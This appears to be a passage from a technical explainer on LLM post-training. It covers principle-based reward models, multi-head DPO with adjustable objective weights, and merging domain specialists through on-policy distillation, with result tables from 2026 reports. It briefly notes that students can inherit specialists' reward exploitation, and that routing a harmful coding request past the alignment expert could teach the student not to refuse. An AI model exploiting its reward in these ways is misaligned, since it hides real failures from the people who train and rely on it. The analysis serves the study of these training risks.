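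A comparison without written reasoning isolates the effect of the format better. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the correct answer, the yes-or-no version scored 76.3% and the Bradley-Terry version 68.9%. But the yes-or-no version used a principle chosen to suit each category of question. With "accuracy of information" as the principle throughout, its score fell to 70.9%, so most of its lead came from matching the principle to the category.

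Wang and colleagues also searched for the best KL coefficient, β. For the policy, they tried 0.01 and 0.05 and chose 0.01. For the reward model that reasons, which they also trained with GRPO, they tried five values from 0.001 to 0.3 and again chose 0.01. A weaker penalty might have worked better for the policy, since 0.01 was the smallest value they tried for it. They report only the chosen coefficients, not the KL divergence each run reached.

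Each training prompt comes with a single principle, and the reward depends only on how well the response follows it. If the principle is clarity, a clear but wrong answer can receive a high reward. Separate principles show which qualities conflict, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a gain in clarity.

### Keeping the objectives separate

The weight on each objective can be chosen after training. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, give one network several output layers, called heads, and train each with DPO on preference pairs for its own objective. The heads share the rest of the network and use the same frozen reference model. To generate text, the software takes a weighted average of the heads' raw outputs (logits) for each possible next token. With two possible tokens,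 if the accuracy head gives one a 90% chance and the other head gives it 20%, equal weights produce 60%, and a weight of 0.8 on accuracy produces 81%.

The tilting formula shows what this averaging amounts to. Suppose two heads have reached the optimal policies for rewards r₁ and r₂, with the same β. Weighting them by w and 1 − w gives

π₁(y)^w × π₂(y)^(1−w) ∝ π₀(y) × exp([w r₁(y) + (1−w) r₂(y)] / β)

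This is the optimal policy for a weighted sum of the two rewards. The equivalence is exact only for whole answers, whereas the method averages token by token, but it shows that separate heads still need a weight. A user can choose that weight after training and change it without retraining.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with objectives for mathematical accuracy and for how engaging the explanation was. They measured engagement with a judge model that they had calibrated against human ratings.

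| Model | Accuracy (%) | Engagement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1 | 50.1 |
| DPO on pooled pairs, one head | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| Accuracy head | 73.5 | 86.7 |
| Engagement head | 72.7 | 88.4 |
| Both heads, equal weights | 72.5 | 87.3 |

Both objectives improved, but the heads ended up almost the same. Switching heads changes accuracy by less than one point and engagement by less than two, so most of the learning must have happened in the shared network.

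Searching while the model writes had a larger effect on accuracy. At each step of a solution, the software sampled several continuations and kept the one that a process reward model scored highest. Combined with the two heads, this search raised accuracy to 80.0%, with engagement at 85.5%. Selecting for engagement instead gave 72.1% accuracy and 90.6% engagement.

The researchers also trained on pairs in which the more helpful answer was the less honest one. Pooling these pairs cut the helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.34 and honesty from 0.30 to 0.07. Using separate heads kept both scores above their starting values. But both scores come from learned reward models, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a preference conflicts with a checker.

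### How 2026 pipelines merge specialists

Several recent pipelines train a separate specialist for each domain, then merge them into one model. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) explains this choice on the grounds that joint training has to reconcile competing updates, and that training on one domain after another makes the result depend on the order. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, also reports that it was difficult to do well in every domain with joint training.

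The merging method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, works like the final stage of GLM-5's training. The new model, or student, writes an answer, and an update reduces the KL divergence from the student to the specialist for the answer's domain.

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared this method with five others on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering from the same supervised model. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement each method kept, averaged over the three domains.

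| Method | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Average the specialists' parameters | 33% |
| Train on the domains in sequence | 78% |
| Fine-tune on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| Add up the specialists' parameter changes | 86% |
| Train on all domains together | 88% |
| Distil from the specialists | 94% |

Distillation had the best average score, but joint training did better on two of the five benchmarks. In the sequential run, instruction following was trained first and kept 98% of its gain, while mathematics, trained in the middle, kept only 57%. None of the three specialists learned from a preference-trained reward model, so the experiment doesn't test combining the two kinds of reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to that test, with one expert for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

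Merging specialists into one student also changes which model the KL divergence is measured against. A specialist's divergence is measured against the supervised model it started from, while the student's is measured against the specialist. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists with the student's KL as the entire objective. *Motif 3* (2026) likewise omits both the original rewards and the penalty towards a reference model.

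Neither omission loses anything if each specialist is optimal for its reward. The derivation of the tilted policy implies that moving the student towards such a specialist is the same as training the student on that reward with the specialist's own KL penalty. Real specialists aren't optimal, so the student can also learn their ways of exploiting the reward and lose variety as they did.

The KMed developers keep a penalty for moving away from a reference model. They use the log-ratio between each specialist and the model it started from as the training signal. Under the formula behind DPO, an optimal specialist's log-ratio equals its reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt.

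The student's starting point matters too. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the student began about 0.04 nats per token from its mathematics specialist. When they replaced that specialist with a much larger Qwen model, the distance rose to about 0.19 nats and the student's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 51.5% to 45.6%, although the larger model was better at mathematics. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts the student from a merge of the specialists' parameters. KL divergence measured from that merged model leaves out all earlier drift.

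The KL divergences of successive training stages can't be added to get the total. If three stages each raise the same Gaussian score by one standard deviation, each stage ends 0.5 nats from its own starting point, but the final model is 4.5 nats from the original, rather than 1.5. A later stage can also undo an earlier one's changes and bring the model closer to the original.

Only one specialist supervises each answer during merging, so where specialists disagree, the routing decides which one the student learns from. In a pipeline like Beam's, a request for harmful code might go to the agentic expert because it is a coding task. The alignment expert would then have no influence on whether the student learns to refuse it.
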